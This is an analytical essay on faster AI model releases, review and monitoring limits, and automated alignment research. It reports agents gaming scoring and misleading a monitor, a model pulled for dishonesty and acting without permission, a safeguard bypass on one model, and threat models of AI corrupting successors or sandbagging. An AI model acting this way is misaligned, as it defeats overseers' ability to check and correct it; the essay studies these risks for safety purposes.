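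The definition of a release makes a much bigger difference. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and adds at least 10 to 12 from American companies. Together, that is almost one a day, but the American figure includes variants and updates of existing models. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts the pace at two new models every three days. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which compiles other people's trackers, lists 223 releases from ten companies.

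The pace is slower and less regular if we count only models that set a benchmark record. In Keenable's figures, the average gap between record-holders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of a Fast Company article, compares the average gaps between flagship releases in 2026. Anthropic's average fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second half so far, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. Anthropic had released only eight flagships that year and OpenAI six, so a single launch could move these averages by several days. The time between entirely new flagships had barely changed at either company. Many of the other launches adapt an existing flagship for a different price or use. For example, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna bring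 the advances in GPT-6 Astra to faster, cheaper models.

Some people read the release dates as evidence of recursive self-improvement. The management scholar Ethan Mollick suggested that a company's releases should speed up if its AI is improving itself, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that two companies were speeding up and three were not. But companies also have commercial reasons to release often. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies time launches to protect their market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic want to go public within the next year.

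### When could releases become daily?

If the industry's average gap of eight days halved every year, it would reach one day in 2029. But the gap shrank by only a quarter between 2023 and 2024. If it kept shrinking at its average rate over the whole period, about 40% a year, it would reach one day in 2030. Segreto gives both dates at different points in his article.

When he extends each company's own trend, Anthropic reaches daily releases around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Google's releases grew further apart in 2026, and on that trend it would never reach daily releases, though it could by 2029 if it repeated its fastest year.

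These dates are extrapolations from three years of data, and Segreto himself doubts them. Part of the recent increase came from companies releasing smaller updates instead of saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. He thinks another halving would need something new, such as faster training or automated research. If AI does automate research, releases could also speed up faster than the trend.

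A company could start daily releases tomorrow by publishing each day's fine-tuned version of its current model. We could infer almost nothing about its rate of progress from how often it released models this way.

### Smaller steps or faster progress?

Daily releases could mean that a company is dividing the same yearly progress into smaller releases, or that progress itself is faster. Smaller releases mostly create more paperwork and more versions to track, while faster progress leaves people less time to react.

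So far, the industry as a whole looks more like the first case. Between 2024 and mid-2026, releases became more than three times as frequent. Over about the same period, the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year. Averaged over all releases in Segreto's count, that is about 1.1 points per release at the 2024 rate of releases and 0.3 at the 2026 rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal pace has doubled suggests the second case may have begun at that company.

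An industry could release models daily without advancing any faster than it does now. Even in Segreto's most aggressive scenario, a year of daily releases multiplies capability by 6.2, or about 0.5% per release. A time horizon that doubles every four months already grows eightfold in a year, though the two measures of ability are not the same.

### A three-week review

If a review lasts 21 days, about as long as METR had with GPT-5, the number of reviews running at once is 21 divided by the number of days between releases. The table also shows how much the time horizon would grow between releases if it doubled every four months, and if it grew ten times as fast, doubling about every 12 days.

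| One release every | Reviews running at once | Growth per release, doubling every 4 months | Growth per release, ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.7 | 19% | 5.5-fold |
| 7 days | 3 | 4% | 49% |
| 1 day | 21 | 0.6% | 6% |

During the review, the time horizon grows about 13% at the slower pace and about 3.3-fold at the faster one, regardless of how often the company releases models. These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has observed the faster pace over any length of time, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

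A single team doing one review at a time would finish about 17 a year. With weekly releases it would miss two models in three, and with daily releases it would miss 20 in 21. The developer could hire 21 teams, but they would all need specialists and secure access to the models, and they would get in each other's way. If one team found a serious fault after two weeks, the 14 newer models would probably share it, and the developer would have to decide whether to stop reviewing those models or finish.

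If progress stayed at its present pace and there were enough reviewers, a company could release a model every day and still hold each one for three weeks for review. Customers would always be using a model that was three weeks old, but the drawback seems small, since its time horizon would be only about 11% shorter than that of the company's newest model.

At ten times the pace, a model released after review would have less than a third of the newest model's time horizon. Companies would face much stronger pressure to skip the review, because doing so would give them a large advantage over those that waited. Reviewers would have to finish in about two days to limit growth during the review to 13%.

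Reviewing models after release is worse, because customers switch to new ones so quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports data from Vercel, whose service connects developers to many AI models. Development teams adopt new models within days, and use of a typical model peaks within four weeks, then falls with a half-life of about six weeks. A 21-day review that started on launch day would end when use was close to its peak.

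Reviewers would still have to keep checking a model after its successor appears. Tunguz notes that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another service of this kind, come from models that are no longer state of the art. With daily releases, many versions would be in use at once, and a fault in an old one could still do harm.

### Thirty steps that each look negligible

If each daily release were 1% better than the one before, the model would be 35% better after thirty releases and twice as good after seventy. A test whose results vary by 5% from one run to the next would not reveal any single improvement. A rule that required a new review only when a model was 10% better than the previous version would never apply, even after a year.

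*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how frequent changes to a system inside a company could go unreported. A developer assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the developer may have judged each change too small to report. Under the EU's code of practice, for example, a developer must reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model's earlier safety case has been "materially undermined", but the developer itself judges whether it has such grounds.

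Kwon and Casper also mention wider permissions, training launched by the AI itself, and several models working together. Teams can also adapt copies of an assessed system for different jobs, in which case the review of the original doesn't exactly cover any of the copies.

A small update can also make a model worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled it. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. A rule based only on gains in ability could have let this model through. OpenAI caught the problem because it repeated its alignment tests on what looked like a routine update.

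### Comparing with the last model tested in full

The simplest protection against cumulative change is to compare each new model with the last one that was fully reviewed. After thirty successive 1% increases, that comparison shows the full 35% increase.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had assessed comprehensively. A model met this standard if its results on relevant tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their combined effect.

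If neither had happened, Anthropic's policy required no further testing, though the company's responsible scaling officer could still order it. If either had happened, the company aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month.

The interval was originally three months. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days allowed better testing, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had found that a three-month schedule led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods.

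This is a good reason, since a shallow test every three months can be less useful than a careful one every six. But the time between tests grew while releases became more frequent. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the old assessments with risk reports every three to six months, covering all publicly released models and some internal ones. In 2024, when Anthropic released a flagship about every 116 days, there was usually at most one release in three months. At its 2026 pace, there are between three and six releases in three to six months.

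Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model, so it examines models released between risk reports. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The comparison is with all those models, not just the latest one, so a series of small improvements would eventually require an analysis, though Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

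Faster progress would make both kinds of trigger less effective. With a fixed six-month interval, models would improve more between assessments. A capability trigger adjusts to the pace, but it could require assessments more often than testers can complete them. An example in Anthropic's current policy supposes that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes about 230 days. At ten times the pace, it would take 23 days. Anthropic allowed a month for a full assessment in 2025, so a second assessment would be due before the first had ended.

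A safety margin could give testers more time. If they can show that even a much better version of the model would stay below the danger threshold, they can wait longer before testing again. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, but the company later dropped the figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large the margin should be. At a faster pace, testers would need a larger margin or an earlier next test, and both depend on predictions that Anthropic was not confident it could make.

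### Sampling

If there are too many versions to review, people can review some in full and run only automated tests on the rest. If the reviewers randomly choose which versions to review in full, the developer cannot prepare an especially well-behaved one for them.

Reviewing only some of the daily releases works for faults that last. Suppose each review takes 21 days, and a team reviews one release at a time, starting on the newest version as soon as it finishes the previous review. If a fault appears the day after a review starts, the team begins to examine an affected version about 20 days later and finishes 21 days after that, so the fault could go unnoticed for about six weeks. A fault that exists in only one version has less than a 5% chance of being in a version the team reviews, because the team reviews only one version in 21.

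Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one bad version could do in a day. Waiting until the next sample to catch a version that gives worse travel advice is fine, but waiting that long is too dangerous if the version helps somebody design a virus or copies its own weights to an outside server.

### Staged rollout

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and widen access after seeing how those users fare. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes how, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the US government's request, reportedly because of the model's cybersecurity ability.

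The restrictions on Fable 5 came after its release. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June. Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from searching for security weaknesses, and on 12 June the government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended everyone's access. It restored access on 1 July with a system to detect and block attempts to get around the safeguards.

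Finding the problem took three days at most, but fixing it and satisfying the government took another 19 days. A company releasing daily would have had 19 newer versions by then, all of which might have needed the same fix. It could have paused releases, but that would have meant giving up its daily schedule until the problem was fixed and the government was satisfied.

A staged rollout also needs time at each stage. If trusted partners get each version only one day before everyone else, they will probably catch little beyond crashes and obvious misbehaviour. If they test each version for three weeks, the company is back to running 21 trials at once.

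The method doesn't work at all for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded to run themselves. At least 61 of the 223 releases in Keenable's list, or 27%, were open-weight.

### Continuous monitoring

A monitor checks what a system does no matter how recently its weights changed. Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. It plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflict with its published principles for the model.

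This remedy suits daily releases best of those discussed so far, because it needs the fewest human hours per version. But it works only once the system has started to act, so it can show that a model has not yet done something dangerous, but not that the model is unable to. An evaluation can test for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

Each time the developer strengthens the monitor to keep up with the models, someone has to test the new monitor. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, both may miss the same things. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could one day do much of the work behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. At that point, according to the policy, analysts should carefully consider whether key evidence is suspect. People would have to do this slow work when they had the least time for it.

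A plausible system for daily releases would combine these methods, since none replaces the others. It would monitor every version, run automated tests comparing each with the last fully reviewed model, widen access in stages, and have people review a random sample and any model that crossed a threshold. This system could probably handle the present rate of progress divided into small daily steps. At ten times that rate, models would cross thresholds too often for people to finish the reviews.

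### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution to a similar problem with medical software. A program that reads scans may improve when its maker retrains it on new images, but a new application for every update would be slow for both the maker and the agency. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan."

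The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. In the plan, it lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the agency's approval.

An AI developer and a regulator could agree on a similar plan. It might allow the developer to make a model cheaper to run or better at following instructions, as long as every version passed a fixed set of tests and the total change since the last full review stayed below a limit. Giving the model new tools or wider permissions would require another review. Reviewers would then spend their time on the rules for changes instead of on each change.

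The comparison is limited because a medical device has a stated purpose and its maker can count how often it misses a tumour, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses. Training can also give a model unplanned abilities that no list of expected changes would include. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the tests in such a plan would have to cover more than the changes the developer intended.

An opinion article in the Observer argues that AI models should go through safety testing before release, as new drugs do, while development continues at full speed. Drug approval is a strong check, but a drug stays the same after its trials. The FDA's rules for software are a better guide for a product that changes daily.

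### Do frequent releases help people learn?

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Users try things that no tester thought of. If society encounters each new ability early and in a weak form, it can adapt, and developers can fix mistakes while the consequences are still small. On this view, many small updates are far safer than one large release after years of secrecy.

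Releasing a model can expose faults quickly. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, for example, came to light within days of its release. Small steps between versions also make it easier to find the cause of a fault. If a fault arose during the past 21 versions and a test can reproduce it reliably, engineers can find the version that introduced it in about five tests by repeatedly halving the range.

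Frequent releases also make each one easier to cancel. A company that had spent two years on one model would find it much harder to drop. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its head, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business. thezvi thought the release cycle had become too fast anyway, and that OpenAI could skip a version and learn from the failure.

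People learn from a release only if they have time to notice what happened and act on it before the next one. Some effects show up within hours, but others take months, such as a gradual change in how students learn or the effect of AI on a beginner's skill in a biology laboratory. With daily releases, later versions would already be in use before anyone had learned much from the first, so a hundred small steps could give people no more warning than one large step over the same period.

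Iterative deployment also assumes that early mistakes are small enough to survive and correct. That was true of Fable 5, whose maker could switch it off. Iterative deployment also works only if the public version is close to the company's best model. If the internal models are far ahead, the public is learning about systems the company has already surpassed.

### What release dates leave out

Customers want a product to stay stable, so developers have a reason to freeze a version and name it. Kwon and Casper point out that this reason doesn't apply inside the company. Staff can adjust a model whenever they like, and there may be no particular day when an experiment becomes a tool everyone relies on. A developer could improve its internal models daily and release nothing for a year.

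Internal versions often have fewer safeguards too. Some companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

GPT-6.1 Astra's release was cancelled, so no count of releases includes it, but OpenAI still hopes to use its base model for further training and for future members of the GPT-6 family. Cancelling a release therefore protects customers but does not necessarily slow development. The Observer article also separates the two, recommending that releases be slowed and research left alone. But if the main danger comes from AI that helps build its successors, that rule would not address most of the danger.

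The laws on internal use are patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. Kwon and Casper think it probably does in most cases, because the act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They think the act's exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. But a developer must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a system that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

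California and New York laws address internal use more directly. They require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Each developer also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The quarterly reports to the state summarize the company's risk assessments but omit the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to check the summaries.

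A time horizon that doubled every four months would grow by about 68% between two quarterly reports. At ten times that pace, it would grow about 180-fold.

A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but its main penalty applies only when a company makes a system available outside the company. Officials would also have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a system used only internally. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, but the register does not show which internal systems they run. Ziosi and her co-authors concluded in November 2026 that California still needed a response to the possibility of AI fully automating its own development.

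Anthropic's policy goes further than these laws in one respect. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. As with the legal deadlines for reporting incidents, though, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. Its next risk report must also cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

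Regulators could ask every frontier developer when most of its employees got access to each internal model, which is the date METR used for Anthropic. They could also ask for a record of major changes to each model's training, tools and permissions. This information would measure the pace of development better than any list of public launches, and Kwon and Casper describe no existing rule that would provide it.

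## Can alignment research keep up?

An evaluation can reveal that a model deceives its users, but someone still has to work out why it does so and how to train the next model not to. This work is alignment research, and until recently people did nearly all of it. If AI speeds up capability research, the work of making models more powerful, while alignment research stays at human speed, less alignment work will go into each new model. The companies' answer is to have AI do alignment research as well.

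### The hopeful argument

An AI that can devise training methods, run experiments and interpret the results can use those skills to make a model safer as well as more powerful. A company can run thousands of copies on either safety or capabilities research. So the two should accelerate together, and if both move ten times faster, alignment should be no further behind than it is now. Anthropic has adopted this as a goal, and its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls automation increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself.

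The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He borrows the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) from the alignment researcher Jan Leike for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People who built one wouldn't have to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, because the AI could help. Building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would be one. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. He adds that capability researchers also assume they will have AI help, since nobody expects people to design a superintelligence by hand.

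People could still read the research as it came out and step in only when they found a problem, so their slower speed need not hold the AI back. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the work.

Two experiments in 2026 tested parts of this plan. Both came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the company had an interest in the outcome, but the researchers released their code for others to check.

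### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The agents had to find a way to make the student perform as well as it would have if all the labels had been correct.

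Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has gained 15 of the possible 20 points and scores 0.75.

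In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and scored 0.97. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The gap is impressive, but the people tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. On the other hand, the hopeful argument relies on exactly how easy it is to buy another 700 hours of AI labour.

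The agents' best method also worked on new data, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the coding results. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests this early trial was too simple because it tested only one idea. It also warns that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

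The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. Others found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the system.

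### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of training a model to behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), revealing private information, and complying with disguised harmful requests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced some failures of this kind with little human help.

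For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read the existing research, wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before each attempt and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training the model to copy a stronger model's answers.

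A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and when applied to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke it.

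For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Both Anthropic and the researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them. The agents made around 150 scored attempts per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck. One of Anthropic's charts also exaggerates the difference. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was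 only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The costs make this attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that trained the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

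People may already be less useful for suggesting research directions. After the April experiment, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, described setting the research direction as the only meaningful role left to people. In August, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. The agents in both groups had first read the same human research, so the result shows only that one more human idea at the start made little difference.

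As a side effect, the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because their test was too small to tell such drops from chance. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

The final trial was the most like a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of simulated audit that produced these scores, so its version of Opus may be worse in situations the audit didn't cover.

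### Research without a score

In both experiments, a computer could score the agents' work. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that could be scored this way for the April study, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. AI has done worse on research that a computer can't score. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions, the original authors rejected both results. METR found Claude Mythos 5.1 worse than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

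Carlsmith argues that a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. No single score measures its quality, but researchers can make predictions and test them, and people have a good record of judging such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include proposing a safety method that nobody can test yet, deciding which dangers to prepare for, and combining many pieces of evidence into a case that a system is safe. People still disagree about such questions after years of debate, so it is hard to say what a correct answer from an AI would be.

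Even experimental work can be hard to follow at this scale. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also tended to raise the score while missing the point of the question.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why an agent's mistakes may be harder to catch than a person's. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. The mistakes may also differ from those people make, and some solutions may rest on arguments people can't evaluate. Because the agents share weights and training data, many may be wrong in the same way.

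Shared errors matter most when a safety team combines evidence from several studies. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is 20%. A team that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk of missing the flaw by a factor of more than 600, even if it had estimated each study's reliability correctly.

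Research could also go wrong by asking the wrong question. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls airliners of the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. Engineers had tested whether the automation met the specification, but specialists in human behaviour from outside the field had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing.

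Some of these objections have good replies. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. Scored research can also help with the rest. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how well people judge difficult work when one AI criticises another's answer, or on how to read a model's internal workings. Anthropic picked the problem of learning from a weak teacher partly because better methods might help train AI on tasks that people can judge only roughly.

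In Carlsmith's plan, AI first takes over the research that people can check, then uses it to improve the checking of everything else. I find this more convincing than the claim that both kinds of research will automatically speed up together. But the plan needs time between the two steps, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough.

### The slow fifth

Amdahl's law applies to alignment research too, so the part that stays slow limits the overall speedup. Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster while the other 20 days stay at human speed. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as before. The work still done at human speed has grown from 20% to 71% of the total time.

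The slow part would include deciding whether a surprising result is right, doing conceptual work, and getting people to agree that the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. If capability research had the same 20% of slow work, it would speed up by the same amount. But if only 5% of it stayed at human speed, it would pull ahead:

| Speed of the automated work | Alignment research, 20% at human speed | Capability research, 5% at human speed |
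|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 20 times |

For each unit of capability research, about half as much alignment research gets done as before in the first row, and less than a third as much in the second. Faster AI widens the gap because the slow work already takes up most of an alignment project. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones.

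Part of capability research is slow because people still choose which experiments matter and whether to risk an expensive training run on an idea. Agents also cheat on coding tasks, not only on alignment tasks. Carlsmith finds this somewhat comforting, since companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to check AI's work, and alignment researchers can use the same methods.

Failures are harder to detect in alignment research than in capabilities research. If a new training method doesn't make a model more capable, a company can usually see this in its test scores and try something else. A failed alignment method can appear to work until the model meets a situation that nobody tested. Companies should therefore demand much stronger evidence for a claim of safety than for a capability improvement.

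Alignment research may have an advantage because some of it needs fewer chips. If a shortage of computing power holds back capability research, alignment researchers whose experiments need only a small model and half an hour could speed up more. But the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows that results from small models don't always carry over. Carlsmith also notes that experiments would quickly need a lot of computing power if researchers had to compare different forms of pre-training to see which ones produce deceptive models.

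Chen and colleagues raise the concern that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. In 48 hours, a researcher can run up to 96 half-hour trials one after another, but cannot finish one that takes three days.

People can partly choose how much work stays at human speed. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that requiring human approval for AI's decisions about safety, ethics or law could slow capability research as well, and he called this a potentially "very sensible bottleneck".

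### Corrupted successors

An AI that does alignment research could have goals of its own and pass them on. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI might corrupt every later one. It could do this from inside the data centre, by recommending a training method with a hidden weakness or doing mediocre work on the research most likely to expose its misalignment.

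Carlsmith offers several ways around this. The first AI systems good enough for the job may not be scheming (his word for secretly seeking power), especially if they resemble today's models. Researchers may also learn to detect or prevent scheming, or use AI that does narrow tasks and has no long-term goals. As a last resort, people could use a system they don't trust, but only for work they can check thoroughly. He thinks this might work for experimental research, but he finds it frightening and would rather slow down.

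Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and many described their plans openly in their reasoning. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about an AI that wanted to corrupt its successor and knew it was being watched.

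Narrow limits on the work can help. Sonnet 5 could only write training data for Opus 4.8, and one person could read its final set of 2,400 examples in a working week, at a minute each. The reader might still miss the combined effect of examples that look harmless individually.

### Methods that stop working

Davidson also said in his talk that progress might accelerate at about the point when AI became too capable for people to understand and supervise its actions, so existing alignment methods could start to fail just when there was least time to replace them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes might leave little margin for error if the methods then failed suddenly. Even honest AI researchers of human-level ability might be unable to work out how to align a superintelligence.

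The August results are somewhat reassuring because the methods still worked on larger models. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), and at the recent rate of 14 points a year, the frontier advances that far in about seven weeks. If each model aligned a successor only slightly better than itself, the process might keep working for a long time, but every successor would need its own alignment run and its own check. At ten times the present pace, a two-point advance would take about five days, and Sonnet's 60-hour run would take up half of that time before anyone had looked at the result.

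Nobody has tested how far apart the two models can be. In the Opus trial, Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the better behaviour lasted through extensive further training on other tasks, when trouble would be most likely.

### Who still understands the research?

Chan and colleagues point out that as AI takes over more of the work, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it. Researchers learn to recognise suspicious results partly by producing some themselves. A new employee who has only ever approved an agent's experiments may not recognise a broken one. The loss would be gradual, and a company might not notice it until it needed someone to disagree with the AI.

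One remedy is to make the research easier to read. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they knew its score, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor checked that the paper matched the code. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can understand, because they expect agents that optimise only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science".

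A readable paper helps only if someone can judge it. Companies could have people repeat a random sample of the experiments without AI, which would keep their skills up and show how often the agents were wrong. But this would be slow, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to drop it first. People could move to more valuable work, such as designing tests, but they would have to design them for failures they no longer encountered directly.

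### Which research comes first?

Even if AI can do alignment research, companies might use it mostly for other work. A company could, for example, assign 95% of its automated researchers to improving capabilities. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to respond. He cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued in 2025 for differential acceleration, which means speeding up the risk-reducing uses of AI first.

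The order in which a company uses a new model for alignment and capability research can matter a lot. Suppose the company used the model only for alignment research for three months before letting it do capability research. At 3.6 times the old pace, the company would get almost eleven months' worth of alignment work done in that time.

Alignment research would need more than spare chips to keep up. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few good examples to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Somebody also has to build the tools and training tasks that make AI good at this work, and companies have so far had more reason to build them for coding. Davidson proposed that companies commit to using their abundant AI labour to reduce risks. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support alignment research with tax incentives, prizes or a share of computing power.

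Market pressure already encourages some alignment research, because customers don't want a model that lies about its work. That pressure is weakest for failures customers never see, including those of models a company uses only internally. Alignment research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. Better ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks make it safer, but they also help companies train it to do more of those tasks, so a programme to speed up alignment first could speed up capabilities too.

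### How would anyone know?

A falling rate of observed bad behaviour would not show that alignment research is keeping up, since models might only have become better at hiding it. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. A developer could therefore report better alignment scores with every release while falling behind on the problems that matter most.

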